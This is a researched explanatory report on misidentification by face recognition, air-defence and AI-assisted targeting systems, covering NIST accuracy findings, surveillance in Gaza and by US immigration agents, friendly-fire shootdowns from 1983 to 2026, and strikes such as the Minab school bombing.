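Outside the conditions it was designed for, face recognition software misses more people and can also produce more false matches. In one of Grother's examples, an image of 32 by 24 pixels got a high similarity score with a photograph of someone else. NIST also found that the false match rate rose as people turned their heads away from the camera. This is probably because a tiny or averted face shows few distinguishing details, so the network represents many different people similarly.

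A drone can easily produce images this small. The camera from the section on look-alikes has a 10-degree field of view and produces a picture 1,920 pixels wide. At 100 metres, the picture spans 17.5 metres, so each pixel covers about 9 millimetres. A face 15 centimetres wide is then 16 pixels across, with the eyes about seven pixels apart. A longer lens would solve this problem, but the drone would still look down at the face. From 50 metres up and 100 metres away along the ground, it sees the face from about 27 degrees above.

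Face recognition has similar difficulties with street cameras. Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows* describes an older NIST study of video in which many faces were small, unevenly lit or turned away. NIST limited the study's databases to 48,000 people because the poor images made recognition less accurate, while its tests with portraits used millions. Today's software is much better, but faces in street footage are still as small.

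Faces also change with age. In a NIST test on a database of 1.6 million people, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. Such a miss can lead to a misidentification if the system then offers someone else as the best available candidate.

### Twins, relatives and demographic groups

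Better photographs do not solve the problem of twins. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested face recognition algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set each threshold so that one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex would match. For five of the best algorithms, the false match rates were:

| Pair | False match rate |
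|---|---|
| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78–85% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3–16% |

These rates come from high-quality portraits. A threshold strict enough to separate the twins would have rejected so many genuine matches that the software would have been useless. A few algorithms gave low false match rates for identical twins, but they also failed to match photographs of the same twin.

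The study excluded ordinary siblings, so it gives no false match rate for them. Brothers share about as many genes as fraternal twins do, so face recognition probably confuses them more often than unrelated people, though a difference in age may reduce the rate. Apple warns that Face ID, which unlocks its phones, is more likely to make false matches for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. An army or police force looking for one brother may therefore identify the other instead, especially if only the other is in its database.

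Hanaoka and colleagues suggest using skin texture to tell twins apart, which would need about 120 pixels between the eyes. In their second set of photographs, from US immigration checks, half the faces had 42 pixels or fewer.

False match rates also differ greatly between groups of unrelated people. Grother shows results for one algorithm that compared pairs of men aged 20 to 35, using the same threshold for everyone:

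| Both men born in | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Kenya | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, the false match rate was about one in a million or lower. The number of false matches in a search therefore depends on who is in the database as well as on its size. At this threshold, searching a database of a million young men from Ghana for another young man from Ghana would produce about 645 false matches. The same search with young men from Poland would produce about 42.

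Searches normally use stricter thresholds, but the differences between groups remain. In a test with the threshold set for a false match in 1 of every 500 searches, Grother highlights false match rates of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Results varied widely between algorithms, so a buyer can reduce the gap by choosing carefully.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that false match rates are often more than 100 times higher for the worst-affected group than for the least-affected, though the absolute differences are often below one percentage point. A gap that small may hardly matter at a passport gate, but a search compares one face with everyone in a database, so the gap in expected false matches is multiplied by the number of people in it.

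### Israel's system in Gaza

The main public account of face recognition in a war is The New York Times' *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024), which relies largely on unnamed Israeli officials. They said the military first used face recognition in Gaza to look for hostages after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, then increasingly to find people with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. The military intelligence unit in charge used software from the Israeli company Corsight. Soldiers carried cameras equipped with the software and set up others at checkpoints on the roads people used to flee the fighting.

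Corsight says its software works when less than half of a face is visible, and its president has claimed that it works from extreme angles, in darkness and on drone images. One officer told the newspaper that the software struggled with grainy footage and hidden faces, and that it had wrongly linked people to Hamas. His account fits NIST's findings about poor images, but he gave no error rate and nobody has published the individual cases.

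Officers also uploaded a database of known people to Google Photos and searched it for faces. One officer thought it matched partly hidden faces better than other technology did. Google replied that the service does not supply identities for unknown people, which is consistent with the officers' account because they had supplied the identities themselves.

The best-known case from Gaza was probably not a false match. On 19 November 2023, soldiers at a checkpoint picked the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha out of a crowd. He had shown no identification, but within half an hour they called him by his full legal name. He says they then beat and interrogated him for two days in a detention centre before returning him to Gaza. He also says soldiers told him his interrogation had been a mistake.

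According to the Israeli officials, the software recognised Abu Toha correctly and found him on a list of wanted people. He was listed because someone from his town had named him as a Hamas operative, but his file contained no specific intelligence to support this. Abu Toha denies any connection with Hamas. The military said at the time that it had intelligence about contacts between several civilians and armed organisations. If the officials are right, better face recognition would not have prevented his detention, because the fault was in the list.

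A later legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, cites UN and research reports of face scans at Gaza checkpoints. It also cites whistleblowers who said the systems had flagged civilians as wanted militants, leading to wrongful arrests and interrogations. Their accounts support the officer's claim that false matches occurred, but they are also testimony rather than measurements.

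Nobody appears to have publicly traced a death to a false face match, in Gaza or elsewhere. This is weak evidence that no such death has occurred in Gaza, because the Israeli military declines to discuss what its systems can do. An officer told The New York Times that his unit had orders to draw up a "hit list" of Hamas members who took part in the October attack, and that it searched video of the attack for information. A false match at that stage could have put the wrong person on the list.

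### Mobile Fortify

In the United States, armed immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street. An officer photographs a face, and the app searches government databases, including passport, visa and border records. According to Mother Jones, officers had been using the app since May 2025. By the time the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) confirmed the app's existence in January 2026, officers had used it more than 100,000 times, according to court filings. The app uses technology from the Japanese company NEC. DHS has not published an error rate for the app.

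*Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, from the Croatian news site tportal, reports DHS's claim that Mobile Fortify uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases. It also cites a figure of about 200 million photographs, which it attributes to the US technology news outlet 404 Media. "High" means little without a number, because even a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 200 false matches per search of a database that size. Over 100,000 scans, the app would name the wrong person 100 times if it erred in one scan in 1,000, and 1,000 times if it erred in one in 100. Public information does not show which rate is closer to the real one.

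The strongest public evidence of a wrong result is testimony in an Oregon lawsuit. Agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detained seven farm workers in October 2025. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that an agent testified that a face search for one of them returned a "very similar person" called Maria, which was not the detained woman's name. This evidence comes from the side that ran the search, so it does not depend on the woman's word.

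However, the agent said she was unsure whether the two were the same woman. Her testimony shows that the search returned the wrong candidate, but not that the app presented that candidate as a definite match. In footage of the same operation, an agent said Mobile Fortify could not find a match for another worker. Failing to find a match is not misidentification, and is the correct result if the person is not in the database.

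404 Media also reported in January 2026 that the app had given a detained woman two wrong names, according to tportal. She may be the woman in the Oregon case, so the two reports should not be counted as separate errors without further evidence.

Another alleged error rests on one man's account. Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a Somali American driver and US citizen, refused to show identification to agents at Minneapolis airport on 7 January 2026. Video shows an officer scanning his face with a phone. Abdullahi told Mother Jones that the app brought up the profile of someone called "Ali". The officers tried again, failed to identify him and left. DHS declined to answer questions about the incident. Even if the app did show that name, it may have correctly matched his face to a record with the wrong name, which would look the same to the officer as a false match.

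The app can also correct a human error. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* reports that agents in Chicago handcuffed Jesus Gutiérrez, a US citizen who had no physical identification on him. By his account, a face scan confirmed he was telling the truth, and the agents released him after driving him around for about an hour. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports that officials credit the app with reducing detentions of people with legal status. This may be true, but checking it would require figures on both correct and incorrect matches.

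The American Civil Liberties Union is suing DHS, and one of its lawyers, Nathan Freed Wessler, argues that ICE uses face recognition in the conditions that cause the most false matches. NIST's results on poor images and demographic groups make his claim plausible. They don't provide an error rate for Mobile Fortify, because that rate also depends on the version of NEC's software, the match threshold and the photographs agents take.

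The opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes the app as integral to the 2026 enforcement campaign in Minnesota. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests, but that total is not limited to people agents had scanned.

ICE plans to give local police a face-scanning app for checking immigration status. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that the app could go to more than a thousand agencies. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states and the database at 250 million. At the same false match rate, each search would produce a quarter more false matches than a search of 200 million.

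### When police treat a candidate as proof

Several US police forces have arrested the wrong person after face recognition software suggested that person as a candidate. Grother lists two older examples, the arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. Neither man was the one in the search photograph. These cases show a combined error by the software and its users, because an officer had to accept the candidate before an arrest could follow.

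In *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, McConvey (2026) reports on a woman who spent six months in jail, and calls the face recognition match in her case false. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match as probable cause, the level of evidence that US police need for an arrest, without corroborating it. Police in Jacksonville also treated face recognition candidates as probable cause when they should have investigated them as leads, according to McConvey (2026) in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

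A person who compares the two photographs may not catch the error. Grother finds software far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. A search also makes the reviewer's task harder because it returns the most similar faces among millions, so an innocent candidate is likely to look much like the suspect. People can do better than software at ruling someone out, for instance by noticing a small mark that appears in only one of the photographs.

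Independent evidence, such as proof that the candidate was in another city, does not depend on how similar the faces look. It matters even more if an investigator has lowered the similarity threshold to get a result. Grother gives the example of a search in the style of Clearview AI that returns nothing at a threshold of 45 but returns two leads at 42, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. If the leads are two different people, at least one of them must be the wrong person.

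## When have air-defence and missile-warning systems taken one object for another?

Air-defence systems have mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles several times, and official inquiries have examined these errors more closely than most other misidentifications by weapons. Most of these systems follow fixed rules written by engineers, and most predate modern machine learning. They classify an object by how it moves and whether it answers a radio signal, so a look-alike in these cases is an object that flies like a target.

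### How a system classifies a track

A radar repeatedly measures an object's direction and distance. Software links the measurements into a track, a record of where one object has been. If the object moves 2.2 kilometres in ten seconds, it is flying at 220 metres a second. The software works out course and changes in height in the same way and compares the results with stored rules for each type of threat.

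The radio signal comes from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. A ground station or ship sends a coded question, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. The question can take several forms, called modes. The cases below involve Mode 1, an unencrypted military code, and Mode 4, an encrypted one. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply could mean that the aircraft is an enemy, that its transponder is broken, or that the station lacks the right codes.

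Suppose that a rule for recognising a missile aimed at a radar requires an object to be descending towards the radar without an IFF reply. The real criteria are secret, but with invented speeds, a broad and a narrow version might give these results:

| Object descending towards the radar | Speed | IFF reply | Broad rule (over 150 m/s) | Narrow rule (over 500 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 700 m/s | No | Missile | Missile |
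| Jet coming in to land | 220 m/s | Yes | Not a missile | Not a missile |
| Same jet, broken transponder | 220 m/s | No | Missile | Not a missile |

The narrow rule would miss a slower missile, so engineers who don't know what an enemy will fire tend to write broad rules.

An object's course towards a radar is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. A track 40 kilometres away whose course points three degrees to one side of the radar will pass about two kilometres from it (40 × sin 3°). Air defences usually stand near the airfields and ships they protect, so returning friendly aircraft also fly towards them.

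### The British Tornado, March 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado GR4A jet that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The crew of the Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent and Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Their screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew believed they were the target. The computer identified these missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The inquiry found that its criteria, which covered the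 many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, were too broad for the known threat from Iraq.

The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but it got no reply from the Tornado. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's transponder before the engines started, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The airmen could have followed the procedures for returning without IFF only if they had known that theirs had failed.

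The battery also lacked the Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft used, which the inquiry counted as a contributing factor. The codes would not have helped on this flight, however, if the power failure disabled the whole transponder.

The crew had about one minute to decide, during which a missile flying at 700 metres a second would cover 42 kilometres. According to a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and fired when the jet was 25 kilometres away. The battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The Ministry of Defence said that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

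Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which encourages automation bias (covered in a later section). They had practised recognising generic threats, but their training gave little attention to false alarms. This crew's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, though a person still decided to fire.

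The computer misclassified the jet, and a tighter classification rule or a working transponder would probably have prevented the launch. The Ministry of Defence also found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, but that those rules were too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

### The US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reports that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

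The main public review is by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. According to its unclassified summary, Patriot units fired at one coalition aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile and another classified as a ballistic missile. The summary doesn't specify which was which, but the first description fits the Tornado, so White's jet was evidently the second.

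A jet flying home does not move much like a ballistic missile, and the summary does not explain the error. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a false missile track, possibly caused by interference between radars. He writes that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, without realising that the battery would then fire because it was in automatic mode. If he is right, the system tracked a missile that did not exist, and its interceptors hit a real aircraft nearby. The Defense Science Board says, more cautiously, that the data on such incidents are often insufficient to determine the exact causes.

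It reaches firmer conclusions about the general problems. Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic because it was designed for heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

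This is the base-rate problem from the section on confidence. If 1% of those flights had a silent transponder, there would be 410 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so about 98% of silent objects would be friendly. Even at 0.1%, friendly flights would outnumber missiles by 41 to nine. Speed and height can distinguish most of these flights from missiles, but only if the rules for them are strict enough.

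The US Army knew before Patriot's friendly fire incidents that the system had trouble identifying aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that the share of aircraft positively identified in earlier exercises "remains too low". The briefing advised crews to operate Patriot manually and to avoid leaving batteries cut off from their headquarters. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said that tests had exposed identification problems as far back as the early 1990s.

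In a third incident that the Defense Science Board reviewed from the same war, a US pilot made the opposite mistake and fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Weather was not a reported factor in the Patriot shootdowns. The clearest case of light and weather misleading a military warning system happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Soviet early-warning satellites carried infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of missiles leaving US bases. The satellites viewed the bases at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would appear against black space rather than the sunlit Earth.

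Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States and gave the report its highest reliability rating. It then reported four more launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to advise his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, although he later said he had not been certain.

Petrov's main argument was that a country starting a nuclear war would not open with five missiles when it had about a thousand. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new. The staff watching the satellite's visual images had not seen a missile. Ground radars, which would detect missiles only later in their flight, then found nothing either.

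Later accounts attribute the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds when the sun, the satellite and the US missile fields were unusually aligned. The sensor correctly recorded a bright infrared source where a missile might appear, but the software wrongly classified it as a missile. A satellite at a different viewing angle would probably not have received the same reflection.

The evidence here is weaker than for the Tornado. The Soviet Union never published an inquiry, and the story came out in the 1990s through Petrov and other retired officers. The sunlight explanation fits how the satellites worked, but outsiders cannot check it against the original data. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide on a response, and the radars would have given them a second source of information, so popular accounts that credit him alone with preventing a nuclear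 war probably overstate his role.

### Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International Airlines 752

In two of the deadliest air-defence errors, the classification software was probably not the main problem.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The cruiser's crew took the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired about seven minutes after take-off.

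The USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, used Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking with weapons control. A US Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. Several sailors had reported the airliner descending and speeding up as it approached. The recordings showed it climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet and sending a civilian transponder code.

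One operator had reported a military code linked to F-14s. The inquiry thought his equipment was probably still set to the area around the airport, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The inquiry also suggested that stress and an expectation of attack had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously. Officers on the nearby frigate Sides tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

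The system's height data were correct, but the design of its displays contributed to the error. The large displays did not show height, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The inquiry recommended improving the displays. A perfect classifier might also have helped by labelling the track as an airliner, if the crew had believed the label.

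An Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737, after it took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020. The plane was shot down, and all 176 people on board were killed. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq hours earlier. Iran's accident investigators reported that the unit's crew had moved their mobile launcher and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings off by about 107 degrees.

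With such an error, an airliner flying north-west on a heading of 310 degrees would appear to be flying north-east at 57 degrees. An aircraft leaving the airport could therefore look like an incoming attacker. The radar could measure the aircraft's distance and speed correctly and still give the operator a false course. According to the Iranian report, the operator tried to contact his command centre, got no answer and fired without the approval he needed.

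The misalignment would explain much of the error, but the claim that it happened rests on Iran's account of its own unit. A Canadian government team concluded in 2021 that the shootdown was not premeditated and criticised Iran for not supporting its explanation with evidence. A misalignment would also not explain why Iran left its airspace open to airliners that night.

### The cruiser Gettysburg, December 2024

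Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet whose two crew members had just ejected, and both survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a War Zone article that draws on the Navy's inquiry, reports that the ship's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired anti-ship cruise missiles and drones at the carrier group in the preceding hours.

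Gettysburg also used Aegis, but several sources of information had failed. Its IFF equipment often left old data on the display and did not match replies to the right tracks, among other faults. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had broken down repeatedly. The crew had also reduced the ship's main radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

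Air Force Times (2025) reports that the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew thought that IFF and Link 16 were working and that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Those two false beliefs implied that an unknown object approaching the ships was hostile. The pilots tried to correct the error by voice, saying "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the attack.

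The inquiry blamed Gettysburg's captain as well as the equipment, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. The inquiry also found that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. A senior officer told The War Zone that the Navy found the IFF software problem across its fleet, and another said the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

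In both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, an aircraft was returning to a place that the air defences were protecting, and the IFF check failed. The Patriot computer had labelled the Tornado as a missile, but in the Gettysburg case, according to published accounts, the tracks had no reliable identity and people then treated them as missiles.

### The drone at Tower 22, January 2024

Inquiries do not always confirm early reports of misidentification. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two unnamed officials who said that the troops might have mistaken it for a US drone returning at the same time and so not tried to shoot it down.

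Within weeks, other officials told reporters that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect. A report in The Spokesman-Review said that this appeared to undermine the first account, and that the base had only electronic defences against drones and no weapon that could shoot one down.

The Army's full inquiry at least partly contradicted both versions. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the radar showed an unknown object approaching about four minutes before the explosion. The watch team was following the friendly drone with its surveillance camera as the drone landed, and nobody assessed the new object. The radars could not classify objects as drones.

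Some of the troops said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. If one of those was the attacking drone, a person may have misidentified it, but the published findings do not settle this. The machine's label, "unknown", was correct. Nobody ordered people to take cover, but better classification might have drawn attention to the object and given them time to do so. The inquiry put more weight on poor training, exhaustion and confusion over who was in charge.

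### Cases from 2026

South Korea's military has published the most complete findings on a case from late July 2026, when US Marines flew a reconnaissance drone over Paju, near the border with North Korea. South Korean troops detected it with a thermal camera and a radar, treated it as an unidentified aircraft, and began their response to a drone threat. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. drone nearly downed in chain-of-command breakdown* reports that they came close to shooting it down. They then judged that its shape and flight path did not match those of a North Korean drone, and tracked it until it landed.

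The sensors had made no error. The Korea Times' *Military seeks closer coordination with US forces after drone misidentification* (2026) reports that the US side had texted the flight plan the day before, with the planned altitude in a photograph of an attached document. A South Korean officer thought the message was routine and did not pass it on. The US side had also skipped the formal approval required for a flight at that altitude. Closer attention to the drone's appearance and motion helped prevent an attack.

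Public evidence on the other cases is thinner. On 2 March, local time, the US lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said an investigation was under way. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later cited unnamed sources who suspected a single Kuwaiti fighter responding to Iranian drones. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports the pilots' claim that their intrusion caused the confusion. None of these accounts establishes what Kuwaiti sensors showed.

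In February, the US military used a laser to shoot down a US border agency drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, according to lawmakers cited by Fortune (2026). Earlier that month, the border agency had fired a laser near El Paso. An unnamed official told NPR that the agency had mistaken a party balloon for a drug cartel's drone and shot it down (Michigan Public, 2026), but Fortune reports that the laser hit nothing. Neither account gives the findings of an inquiry or says whether software had labelled the objects.

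### Sensor, machine, person and cause

The causes below are those that inquiries reported, except for the 1983 alarm, where the only public evidence is later testimony.

| Case | Sensor | Machine output | Human decision | Established cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Infrared satellite | Five missile launches | Duty officer reported a false alarm | Sunlight on high clouds, according to later accounts |
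| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Ship's radar and IFF | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Captain fired at a supposed F-14 | Crew misreported correct data under stress |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot radar and IFF | Anti-radiation missile | Crew fired with about a minute to decide | Broad rules, failed IFF, training and poor communications |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot radar and IFF | Ballistic missile | Unclear from the official summary | Only general faults established, including poor IFF and too much automation |
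| Flight 752, 2020 | Radar of a mobile launcher | Aircraft on a false course | Operator fired without approval | Misaligned launcher and failed communication, according to Iran |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Base radar | Unknown object | Watch team did not assess it or raise the alarm | Distraction, poor training and unclear roles |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Ship's radar, IFF and Link 16 | Unknown aircraft | Captain fired at supposed cruise missiles | Faulty equipment, crew errors and too little joint training |
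| South Korea, 2026 | Thermal camera and radar | Unidentified aircraft | Troops raised the alert, then held fire | Flight plan not passed on and approval skipped |

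## What is known about misidentified targets in AI-assisted strikes?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an armed force striking a ground target that software had mislabeled because of bad weather or a resemblance to something else. Civilians have died in several strikes in which AI reportedly played a part, but the evidence mostly points to other errors, such as a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct detection or an outdated record.

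### A vehicle near Barisha

The 2019 strike near Barisha in Syria, described in the first section, is the clearest public example of a detection that led to an attack. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the attack that followed killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand.

Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book. Shabibi combined Manson's reporting with what Barakat had told NPR in 2019. Shabibi's account doesn't give the label or the confidence score, so the screen may have shown something more alarming than "vehicle", but nothing published suggests this.

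The disputed step is the commander's decision to treat the vehicle as a threat. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of Shabibi's investigation, quotes Barakat as saying that his friends were driving him home and that they had bought coffee on the way. The US military rejected his claim of harm and has not published the results of its second review. The next section covers the law-of-war rule for cases of doubt like this one.

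If Barakat is telling the truth, a more accurate detector would not have helped him, though one that failed to detect the vehicle might have.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe that software chose the drone's final aim point. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, gives their reasons:

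- The drone and others like it carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator.
- It flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones.
- The module in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. Experts could therefore view its stored terrain images and the code that, they said, showed which kinds of objects it would recognise and attack.

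According to this account, people chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there, and the software then had to find a target. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the software had been trained to recognise propane tanks, but that the drone never reached one. It failed to get round a building near the station and exploded nearby.

This description suggests that the causes were a navigation failure and the operators' choice to target a place where civilians buy fuel. A perfect recognition model would have directed the drone at a real propane tank, which might have killed more people. The software might still have made a recognition error, such as mistaking part of the building for a tank or losing track of a tank behind it. Only a record of the camera footage and the software's output could show whether it did, and no such record is public.

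The evidence for autonomy also comes almost entirely from one side of the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people, according to Meduza. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but this does not show what the software did with them. The missing antennas are stronger evidence of autonomy, because without a radio link nobody could have picked the aim point during the approach.

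The Insider reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Even if she is right, the attack is not a documented case of such a system misidentifying its target.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 has received far more scrutiny. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 175, and at least 123 were children. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In March, two US officials said the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

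The school building had stopped being part of a military base years before the strike. The New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off from the neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

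A US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The note had no effect because the tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

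US Central Command (CENTCOM) then generated the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to early findings reported by The New York Times and cited in TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*. People and institutions had kept the incorrect record for years before people acted on it.

### Who or what should have caught the error?

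Accounts of Minab differ mainly over why nobody corrected the record before the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades and that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

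Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. This is plausible because an internet search could have found the school, but nobody has published a test in which a system found it when given the same records. A model comparing two outdated images would have had the same problem as a person.

In July, CNN reported a different failure, which The New Arab summarized in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Officials reportedly ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", and the sources said that this contributed directly to the strike.

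Bloomberg's September account gives AI a larger role. Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Maven helped the military cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the site.

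Palantir replied that others were responsible for the data in Maven and for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven previously had no such check or only a weaker one. A missing check is a serious gap if users believe the check exists, but it is not a misidentification by the software.

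The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile if they describe the same system, because CNN describes people bypassing warnings they had received, while Bloomberg describes people waiting for warnings that never came. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the target-development platform and the staff who trusted Maven did not see them, but neither account establishes this.

Human misidentification may have compounded the outdated record. The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Commercial photographs already showed the football pitch and play markings by then. If the military's images showed them too, whoever looked at those images failed to recognise a school or did not look closely.

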